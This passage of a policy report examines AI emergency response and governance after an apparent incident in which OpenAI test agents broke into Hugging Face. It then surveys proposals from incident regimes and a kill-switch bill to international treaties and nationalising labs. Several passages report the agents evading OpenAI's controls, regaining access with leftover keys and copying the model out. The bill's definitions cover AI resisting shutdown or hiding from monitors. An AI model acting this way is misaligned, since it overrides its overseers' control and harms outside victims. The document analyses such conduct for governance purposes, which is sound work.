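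Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, flew to San Francisco to meet OpenAI and publicly asked it to give independent researchers complete records, according to Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis on 26 August. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates leave out the alarm of 27 June and the week in which nobody connected the two investigations. Outsiders therefore have mostly OpenAI's own account of the decisions that matter most for emergency planning. After an airliner crash in the United States, by contrast, federal investigators choose what period to examine.

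### A pattern across labs

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Meta's and Google's cases involved the same testing partner.

Neither Meta nor Google could see that connection. A lab knows about its own tests, but an outside tester will not normally tell it what happens to other clients. The shared partner may not have been at fault, since few organisations do this work and some overlap is likely. Still, someone should have been able to check, after the first break-in, whether the same weakness affected anyone else's tests. An office that received every lab's incident reports could have asked the partner.

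OpenAI has had other incidents, involving Britain's AISI and the security company Irregular. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI described these as separate from the Hugging Face attack. They may well have been, but outsiders couldn't verify that themselves.

### When should someone raise the alarm?

Several researchers had already proposed ways to handle an AI emergency. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, borrows from the rules for nuclear plants, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a lab would write a "national security case", a safety case limited to national security threats. An incident would be any event that weakens one of the case's claims, so near misses would count. The lab would have to notify a government agency immediately, and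 no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment. Afterwards, it could examine the model to find the cause and require every relevant lab to fix the same weakness.

This last power would help against a pattern like Meta's and Google's. But Ortega's scheme covers only publicly released models, although he notes that it could in principle extend to internal ones. OpenAI would have had no national security case for the research model, and might have argued that the case for GPT-5.6 Sol assumed the safeguards it had turned off for the test.

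When the 24-hour limit starts also depends on what counts as discovery. If OpenAI was deemed to have discovered an incident on 27 June, officials would have known by 28 June, almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If the 24 hours had started on 20 July, officials would have heard on 21 July, the same day OpenAI disclosed it publicly.

A year before the attack, the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warned that labs had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. The decision of 27 June illustrates the problem. The report recommends that governments and labs agree on a definition of loss of control and on signs to look for. Labs would then write procedures for escalating a problem and practise them regularly, while governments would consider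 mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. The report doesn't propose a single commander. OpenAI has since started to write its own triggers based on severity and to settle who may pause work, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart, but nobody has done the same for the whole industry.

### Plans that others can see

Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) argues that labs have concentrated on preventing accidents and neglected planning a joint response in case prevention fails. It proposes a registry of response plans, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a lab. Labs, cloud companies, government agencies and operators of essential services would each file an "if-then" plan in advance, stating what would make them act, what they would do and which resources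 they would commit. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts.

If a cloud company planned to delete any account that an AI agent had hijacked, while a lab planned to study such accounts to find other victims, the registry would reveal the conflict before an emergency. Mengesha also wants standing venues where the parties already know each other, like those in public health and nuclear safety. He thinks openness might greatly improve coordination even without legal commitments, but he would also let the authority make organisations post bonds that they would lose if they didn't follow their plans. The bonds seem important, because a lab facing a costly shutdown will be tempted to decide that its trigger hasn't been met.

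### How drastic should the response be?

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts emergencies by cause and severity. An accidental loss of control results from systems interacting in ways that nobody planned, while an adversarial one involves an AI system that deliberately works against human control and adapts to the response. He recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too quickly. Officials would need to authorise increasingly severe steps against an adversarial system.

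The scheme sorts emergencies into three severity classes. Class 0 calls for measures such as automatic shut-offs and closer monitoring. In class 1, authorities might shut down computing facilities or divide up a national network. Class 2 could mean cutting off electricity and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. The scheme is meant for disasters, and the July incident would hardly count as one. The agents in that incident also fit awkwardly into either category of cause, since they coordinated without anyone planning it but also worked hard to get around OpenAI's controls.

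The most useful part of Gruetzemacher's scheme for an emergency like July's is the order of steps. Responders first contain the system, then remove the threat, and only then relax the containment. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July before it had properly removed the threat, and agents got out again. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain control of the rebuilt service. But the scheme doesn't cover how anyone would detect an emergency, and detection was the first thing to fail in July.

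China has the most established emergency system. Its national plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's four phases: preparing for an emergency, watching for warning signs, responding, and rebuilding. Guidelines from a Chinese standards committee apply these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues would also require labs to test for dangerous abilities and to decide beforehand what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. They compare their proposal to fire-resistant buildings rather than fire escapes, so it deals mostly with the first two phases.

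| Design | Time limit for notice | Who coordinates | Main gap in a case like July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega | 24 hours after discovery | A government agency | Covers released models only |
| Somani and colleagues | None set | Labs and governments together | No single authority decides |
| Mengesha | Set in each party's own plan | A public authority keeps the registry | The authority can't order a halt |
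| Gruetzemacher | None; some measures are automatic | Depends on the severity | Leaves out detection |
| Zhang and colleagues | None of their own | Chinese regulators | Mostly about prevention |

By comparison, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives labs five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report an incident that badly disrupts critical infrastructure. An attack like July's could be over before either deadline.

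### The AI Kill Switch Act

None of these designs gives an official in Washington the power to order a stop today, but the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) relays concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. However, the bill's text is dated 13 July, so the sponsors must have begun drafting it at least eight days before OpenAI revealed its role.

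The secretary of homeland security would issue the orders, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA. The secretary would first have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, though neither could veto an order. The secretary would also have to find that a "covered incident" had occurred, which means one of four things:

- an AI system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
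- its unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million of economic damage
- it hid its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator hadn't intended, for example by changing its own safety restrictions

The secretary could then order the company to stop the model from answering requests, cut off some or all users, or shut the model down completely. The order would have to be proportionate. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, so officials would have no switch of their own. The company would also have to save the model's weights and records, and the government would check that it had complied. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

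The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a large AI system. OpenAI would surely qualify, but it's unclear whether an order could cover a research model it has never offered to customers.

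The bigger problem is that the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws, and the bill requires it to take place in a controlled environment. A test is not really controlled once hundreds of agents are inside another company's computers. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exclusion still applied. Anadolu also concludes that the July incident might not have triggered the bill. Congress could fix this by excluding a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

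The incident must also have already happened, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce act on an imminent catastrophic risk. If both bills passed unchanged, two cabinet members would hold emergency stop powers over the same labs under different rules, and Congress would need to say which of them was in charge.

TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, supports the bill in principle but told Computer Weekly (*US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*) that detection is the real bottleneck. He also warned that an attacker might steal the switch or forge an order, and that shutting down an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyberattack. The events of July support both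 the point about detection and the point about speed, because nobody knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. A stop power would have been most useful on 27 June or 5 July, when only OpenAI had the information to justify using it.

### July again, with a unified command

In the following illustrative replay, the events up to 13 July are real, but nobody set up a command like this one, and the responses are invented. The replay uses the emergency-response version of unified command, in which agencies share one plan and each keeps its own authority.

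The United States has set up similar groups to respond to hacking. After the SolarWinds espionage campaign came to light in December 2020, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The White House set up another in March 2021, after attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email software, and for the first time invited private companies to take part.

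In the replay, Hugging Face calls CISA on Tuesday 14 July to report an attack by AI agents whose owner is unknown. A standing agreement makes this a trigger for declaring an incident, so CISA's duty officer declares one that afternoon. CISA, the FBI and Hugging Face form the command. Every frontier lab sends a liaison, because any of them might own the agents.

The labs are rivals, and Hugging Face won't want to show them its records. CISA therefore keeps the records and asks each lab privately whether it recognises a short list of accounts and server names. OpenAI might recognise its own server on 14 or 15 July instead of 20 July, if Hugging Face has found the name in its records by then. The attack on Hugging Face is over, but OpenAI has several days to shut down its tests before agents get back into OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

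OpenAI now joins the command, much as BP did after its oil spill, because its engineers know where the agents are running. CISA and the FBI keep control of the list of victims, since OpenAI has an interest in a short one. The commanders approve one action plan for the next 12 hours:

| Task | Who can carry it out | Who could compel them in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the systems under attack | Hugging Face | Nobody, but it has every reason to act |
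| Save the models and agents' records, then stop the tests | OpenAI | A court could order it to hand over evidence; no official had clear authority to stop the tests |
| Freeze outside accounts that the agents used | The companies hosting them | A court, in a criminal investigation |
| Provide models that will analyse attack records | Any lab | Nobody |
| Check for similar escapes | Every lab and its testing partners | Nobody, without evidence of a crime |
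| Give the public one account of events | The commanders together | Nobody |

The fourth task would save Hugging Face from having to search for a model willing to help. The fifth might reveal that two labs share a testing partner. The commanders would publish the joint account after telling the victims.

All of this works if everyone cooperates, and in July both companies probably would have. But OpenAI's representative might decide that the tests can continue, as its staff did on 27 June. CISA can issue binding emergency directives to federal civilian agencies but not to a private lab. The FBI could seek a warrant to seize evidence. In April 2021 it used a warrant to remove malicious code from hundreds of private Exchange servers, but that kind of warrant doesn't let an agent run a company's research programme. The Commerce Department could send another letter like the one it sent Anthropic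 in June, but a limit on foreign access wouldn't stop OpenAI's American staff from continuing the tests.

The command would have to ask OpenAI to change its mind. In the oil spill, the Coast Guard's coordinator could overrule BP because Congress had decided in advance who would have final authority. Congress has not decided this for AI labs.

The missing tie-breaker would matter more if the agents came from two labs. Each lab could blame the other's agents for the worst damage, and each would hold records needed to check. Either might refuse to stop until the other did. If the agents had also entered a foreign system, as they did with Australia's Medicare portal, that country's government could send a liaison but couldn't give an American lab orders through the command.

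The plan would end with the conditions for restarting the tests. The commanders might require OpenAI to find every copy of the research model first, which in reality took until 29 July. OpenAI could agree to that condition on Wednesday and restart the tests on Thursday without breaking any order.

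## What would an international authority look like?

CISA and the FBI could run a unified command in the United States, but they couldn't give orders in Australia or China. No international body currently has that authority either. Proposals to fill this gap differ mostly in how much power governments would hand over.

| Design | What it would do | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Set safety standards and check that countries and labs meet them | Inspect; also approve, if a country needs its certificate to buy chips |
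| Treaty limit | Forbid training runs above a set size | Inspect, approve and stop |
| Joint project | Build the most advanced models on behalf of its members | Own; members may also stop rivals |
| Channel between rivals | Pass on warnings and compare methods | None |

Of these designs, the two leading AI powers have agreed only to the channel. Any of the others would need a way to make a state or a lab comply, a way to detect cheating, and a reason for a major power to join. Governments faced the same problems 80 years ago over the atomic bomb.

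### The Baruch Plan

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written in March 1946 by a group of American officials and advisers including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run the plants that could make material for bombs. The group doubted that inspectors could police these plants if states ran them, because the same plants can make fuel for power stations, and inspectors would have to guess what the owner intended. Under the proposal, no state would be allowed to run such plants, so an inspector who found a secret enrichment plant would need no further proof of cheating.

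President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, which he did on 14 June. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban and destroy the weapons first and arrange controls afterwards. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto in an organisation where the United States had far more friends. Baruch's timetable would have let foreign inspectors search Soviet territory while only the Americans had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy theirs without knowing whether controls would follow. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in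 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Historians disagree about whether Baruch's terms ruined a workable plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so he would probably have rejected gentler terms too. The plan offered a fairly good way to detect cheating, but it gave the weaker power little reason to accept.

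### Inspectors on the nuclear model

Governments later settled for nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, member states without nuclear weapons must accept its inspections. The agency can't close a plant, but its board reports violations to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them.

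In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes an International AI Agency that would write safety standards for frontier AI and monitor whether companies and data centres meet them. It would also help member countries use the technology, which would give countries without labs a reason to join.

Belfield would build the agency gradually. Government testing bodies such as Britain's AISI would share results and agree on methods, which governments would turn into standards at their regular AI summits. Monitoring could begin with simple checks, such as whether a company has published the safety policy it promised, and move on to data centre inspections later. The IAEA's first safeguards were similarly limited, covering only research reactors and small power reactors. But Belfield was writing in September 2024. The US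 government has since blocked foreign testers for a time, which showed that it can cut off the cooperation his plan depends on.

Belfield argues that AI training depends on large physical infrastructure, in reply to critics of the nuclear comparison who object that inspectors can't weigh software or lock it up like uranium. By 2030, a frontier run might need 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people. The suppliers are also easier to watch, because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of nuclear equipment under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. This is a good answer for training, but a finished model's weights fit on a few hard drives, and an inspector who counts chips wouldn't notice that someone had copied the weights.

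To make countries comply, Belfield would add a Secure Chips Agreement. Under it, only countries whose AI regulation the agency had certified could import advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would make random checks that chips were still where their owners claimed. Robert Trager and colleagues made a related proposal in 2023. An international organisation would certify countries instead of inspecting companies, and members would restrict trade with countries that failed certification.

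The threat to withhold chips works best on a country that can't make its own. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump told reporters that China would make its own chips if the United States didn't sell them. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 chip while they tried to develop alternatives. He thought they were probably many years behind. If so, the threat is still effective, but it will weaken as China catches up. It would also be hard to use against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

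Another flaw in the nuclear model, and one that matters more for AI, is that the NPT doesn't require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept inspections. They let the IAEA into some civilian sites voluntarily. An AI agency that made the same exception for the United States and China would miss nearly all the frontier labs. Countries that do accept inspections can still cheat. Iraq had accepted IAEA inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that it had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had regularly visited.

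OpenAI has called for an international authority with powers beyond inspection. In 2023, Altman and two colleagues wrote that the largest AI efforts would eventually need something like an IAEA, with powers to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. A year later, in the *Washington Post*, Altman argued for a US-led coalition and named an AI version of the IAEA as one possible model. In June 2026, the company called for an international body able to slow progress. Such a body would need the power to stop or direct training runs, and the IAEA has no comparable power over reactors. If the United States led it, China would want proof that the body wouldn't slow Chinese labs more than American ones.

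### A treaty against large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, thinks that labs are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a ban on any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using today's models.

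These limits are very low. The ban would start at a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the computation the ban would allow. A cluster of 100,000 modern chips, working at 40 percent of full speed, would reach the upper limit in about seven hours. A cluster of 100 would reach the lower one in about three days, so inspectors would have to check small clusters as well as giant data centres.

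An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement and could change the thresholds. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections of suspected sites. Members would gather the chips in monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Monitors would check whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. The United States and China could also carry out their own checks, since neither is likely to trust the other or an international inspector.

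Since better training methods would weaken any fixed limit on computation, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. This looks like the weakest part of the plan, because a few researchers could work out a better training method on a whiteboard, which is much easier to conceal than a large data centre. The plan relies on interviews and whistleblowers to catch them, which would work badly in a country where whistleblowers risk prison.

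Members could punish a violator with sanctions, visa bans and restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. If these failed, members could disrupt a dangerous project, possibly through sabotage or even a military attack. A small country would have to take that threat seriously, but if the United States or China broke the rules, the other members' most realistic response would be to resume their own training.

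Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without the rest of the world, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. So each country has a reason to want the other in the treaty. But the United States would have to give up its lead, and both would have to risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Scher and colleagues argue that these drawbacks are worth accepting to avoid even a 10 percent chance of human extinction, since governments reject far smaller risks from nuclear power. A president who thinks the risk of extinction is close to zero would see no reason to sign.

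Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist yet. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

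A government might be more willing to sign an agreement if it knew how the limits would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. A fixed end date would be easy to verify, but labs that expected the limits to lapse could use the time to prepare for much larger training runs. A council of experts might judge the danger better, though governments would be reluctant to let it decide for them.

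Finke recommends combining a fixed period with a new organisation, set up at the start, that would later specify when development could safely continue. Members could then raise the limit in steps. The organisation would need to choose its conditions carefully, because companies with billions at stake would try to satisfy the wording of those conditions whether or not the danger had passed.

A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke gives the example of a country outside the treaty that acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead. But a member could also abuse the clause by preparing in secret before giving notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in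 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Some researchers suggest hardware that would let the signatories halt one another's AI systems by withholding a digital key. Finke assumes that the signatories couldn't do this, so the main penalty for a great power that broke the treaty would be a damaged reputation. That would be a weak deterrent if the power expected superintelligence to give it a permanent advantage.

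### A laboratory with many owners

The Atomic Development Authority would have replaced national nuclear programmes instead of policing them. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed something similar for AI, called the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban anyone else from developing it.

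MAGIC would own its models and computers, while national governments would ban everyone else from developing advanced AI. Enforcing that ban would require the MIRI treaty's whole system for finding secret training runs, and MAGIC's members would also have to put their best technology into a shared laboratory. The proposal deliberately leaves out the politics of such a ban, so it is better understood as describing a possible outcome than as a plan for reaching it.

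Belfield proposes more modest first steps. The United States, its allies and private companies would form a partnership and run a pilot project. If it went well, they would invest more, fold their remaining projects into it, and then seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield thinks such a project would be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state. That may be true for the allies, but China would see a project led by its main rival, and would be asked to negotiate only after that project had absorbed the partners' other projects. Baruch offered the Soviet Union a similar sequence.

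The allies would also need to decide who controls the project. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, suggest learning from Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States and a small group of other countries founded it in 1964 under temporary rules, which let them start work before settling everything. Comsat, an American company created by Congress, managed the network.

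Each member's votes matched its share of the investment, which gave the United States about 61 percent at the start. That was enough to block any important decision, but to pass one the United States also needed the support of members with at least another 12.5 percent. Permanent rules took effect in 1973, after dozens more countries had joined, and capped any member's vote at 40 percent. An AGI project on this model would have a founding group led by the United States, votes weighted by investment and room for other countries to join later.

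This seems the most plausible way to persuade the United States to share ownership, since it could keep a veto from the start. Smaller members would get a return on their money and a limited but real say. But in 1964, the United States needed foreign partners for the satellite network to work. A satellite call from New York to Paris required a ground station in France, whereas an American lab can train a model without French help. The strongest partners today would be countries such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies make the machines and chips that American labs depend on.

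Intelsat's members had to consult one another before setting up a competing international network, but that rule didn't bind outsiders. The Soviet Union stayed out and helped found a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. A rival would be a bigger problem for an international AGI project, because the two projects would be in a race, whereas satellite networks could exist side by side without much trouble.

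A joint project would also have to watch its own members. A government could send engineers to the shared laboratory and have them bring the laboratory's methods home. The physicist Klaus Fuchs came to the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos with the British team and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Stricter security would reduce this risk, but smaller members would then learn less from the technology they had paid for.

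### A telephone between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun with something much smaller, a first AI dialogue that their officials held during trade talks in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the two sides, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

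Later that month, Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and continue the dialogue. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also said both leaders had agreed to use that term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese foreign ministry still wrote "AI".

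On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump they should work together to keep AI under human control. The next day, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details. Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions. VOA points out that this agreement appeared in no written statement, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

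United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the officials' meeting for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the meeting was still due that month, and argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. By early December, there appeared to be no public confirmation that the meeting had taken place, though it may have happened privately.

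The incident channel would give neither government any of the five powers, but it could help in the first hours of a crisis. Suppose AI agents from an American lab got into a Chinese power company's computers. China might take this for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation from Washington could keep it from retaliating. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, notes that it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case.

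However, the US government can only pass on incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about, and probably hire technical staff to run the channel. The United States has no clear federal requirement for companies to report incidents. Even with a well-staffed channel, the government would have had nothing to pass on in July while OpenAI didn't know that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

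The two sides also need to define what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify. Chan expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for shared risk grades, reporting deadlines and consequences for failing to report. The consequences would be the hardest to arrange, because no one has the authority to impose them on the two governments.

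A government that wanted to cheat would stay silent or deny that the agents were its own. The victim might discover the truth from its own records, as Hugging Face partly did, but by then the warning would be useless. A government can also refuse to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

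Both powers can accept the channel because it doesn't require them to stop any lab or let inspectors into data centres. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could at least decide who will answer the calls.

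## Should the labs be merged into a single project?

An American president who couldn't reach agreement with China could still take full control at home by merging the country's labs into a single project that takes over all frontier development. The government would then direct the work or own it, which are the two strongest of the five powers. A national project would need only the US government to decide on it, whereas international versions such as MAGIC would depend on many governments.

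### From an essay to a call for a programme

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that AI systems would be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027 and that superintelligence would soon follow. He didn't believe the US government would leave such a technology to start-ups, and expected it to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought the labs might stay nominally private but join a venture with the cloud companies and the government, with the core researchers working at a secure site.

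His argument depends heavily on the risk of theft. If an AGI model is a decisive military asset, China will try to steal its weights, so the government has to guard them. Better training methods let a lab build the same model with fewer chips, so the government has to guard those methods too, along with the researchers who know them.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the conclusion. Electricity, aerospace and the internet mattered greatly to the armed forces, but the US government didn't take over those industries. It can keep the final military product secret and leave the rest in private hands. This works less well if the general-purpose model is itself dangerous, because there may be no harmless earlier stage to leave alone.

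In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give their supplies the highest priority. This would have sped the companies up but left them as rivals, a milder plan than the name suggests. An article in Lawfare proposed the Apollo programme as a better model, because AGI would affect far more of society than a single weapon did.

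President Trump's November 2025 order for the Genesis Mission also compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission connects the computers and data of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories to speed up scientific research. But the Alexander Hamilton Society points out that it has no mechanism for bringing in the private companies' work.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that government control will grow in stages. The government would first demand information, then attach conditions to training and release, and then bring the labs into classified work. It would take ownership only if those steps failed or a crisis struck. Some politicians are considering ownership. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, and in June 2026 Trump showed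 interest in public stakes in the leading labs. The government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel.

### How Groves used private companies

In September 1942, the US Army put Leslie Groves, who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon, in charge of building an atomic bomb. Scarce materials went to the war projects with the highest priority, so within days he asked Donald Nelson, head of the War Production Board, for the top priority rating. Nelson refused until Groves said he would have to tell President Franklin Roosevelt to abandon the project because the board wouldn't cooperate.

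The government took land in Tennessee, Washington State and New Mexico and owned the plants it built there, but companies and universities ran most of them. DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Union Carbide ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Chrysler made equipment for that plant, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. Groves had to persuade DuPont, which was reluctant because critics had called it a war profiteer after the First World War. It agreed to work for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and gave up any patents.

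Although the Manhattan Project was a single project, Groves paid for several ways of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work. His contractors could also disagree with the scientists. The physicists' plan for the first Hanford reactor had about 1,500 fuel tubes, but DuPont's engineers insisted on room for roughly 500 more as a margin of safety. In September 1944, the reactor began shutting itself down because one of its by-products was absorbing neutrons. The engineers got it running by loading the extra tubes.

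A government that merged the AI labs would be taking over a mature industry, whereas Groves built one almost from nothing. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls this the crucial difference, since Washington started the bomb project, oversaw all of it and understood the science. The historian Adam Tooze writes in a column carried by Al Bayan that today's leading figures are businesspeople with enormous conflicts of interest, increasingly financed by Wall Street. An article in the South China Morning Post argues that the American state has gone from owner to tenant in the Genesis Mission.

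The bomb project also had a clear end point, because a bomb either works or doesn't. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that AI improves continuously and has no single threshold that gives a country a decisive, permanent advantage. If so, the leaders of a merged project might never be able to declare victory and hand the technology back.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy, and that the government needs more time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI. A crash programme would give it less time. She does think the comparison is useful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of leaving an enormous decision to one person. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of a lab can decide to release a model that people might later misuse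 to harm millions. A merger would be a poor answer to this danger, because it would replace several chief executives with one director, who would probably report to the president who already controls the nuclear weapons.

The nuclear comparison is strongest in the argument for public ownership. Daalder, in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, asks why companies may own a technology that one of their chief executives compares to weaponizable nuclear material. But private companies own American nuclear power stations, under strict licences. The precedent supports state ownership only if a frontier model is more like a bomb than a reactor, which is hard to judge because the same model can write a school essay or break into a hospital's computers.

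### The race that wasn't

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. *Are you really in a race?* recounts that the Nazis had considered a crash programme and decided against it. By late 1944, Allied investigators in Europe had found evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but work at Los Alamos continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left that winter because he saw no further reason for the work, and almost nobody followed him.

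A merged AI project could have the same problem. The government would probably justify it by the need to beat China, and the people running it would have reasons to keep believing that China was close behind. The fear has some basis this time, since China has serious AI companies and The Cipher Brief put the American lead at only two or three months in April 2026. But the people running the project could still misjudge how close China was to a dangerous capability, and accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

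### What the Defense Production Act allows

The law usually suggested as a way to merge the labs is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. It lets the president make companies accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence.

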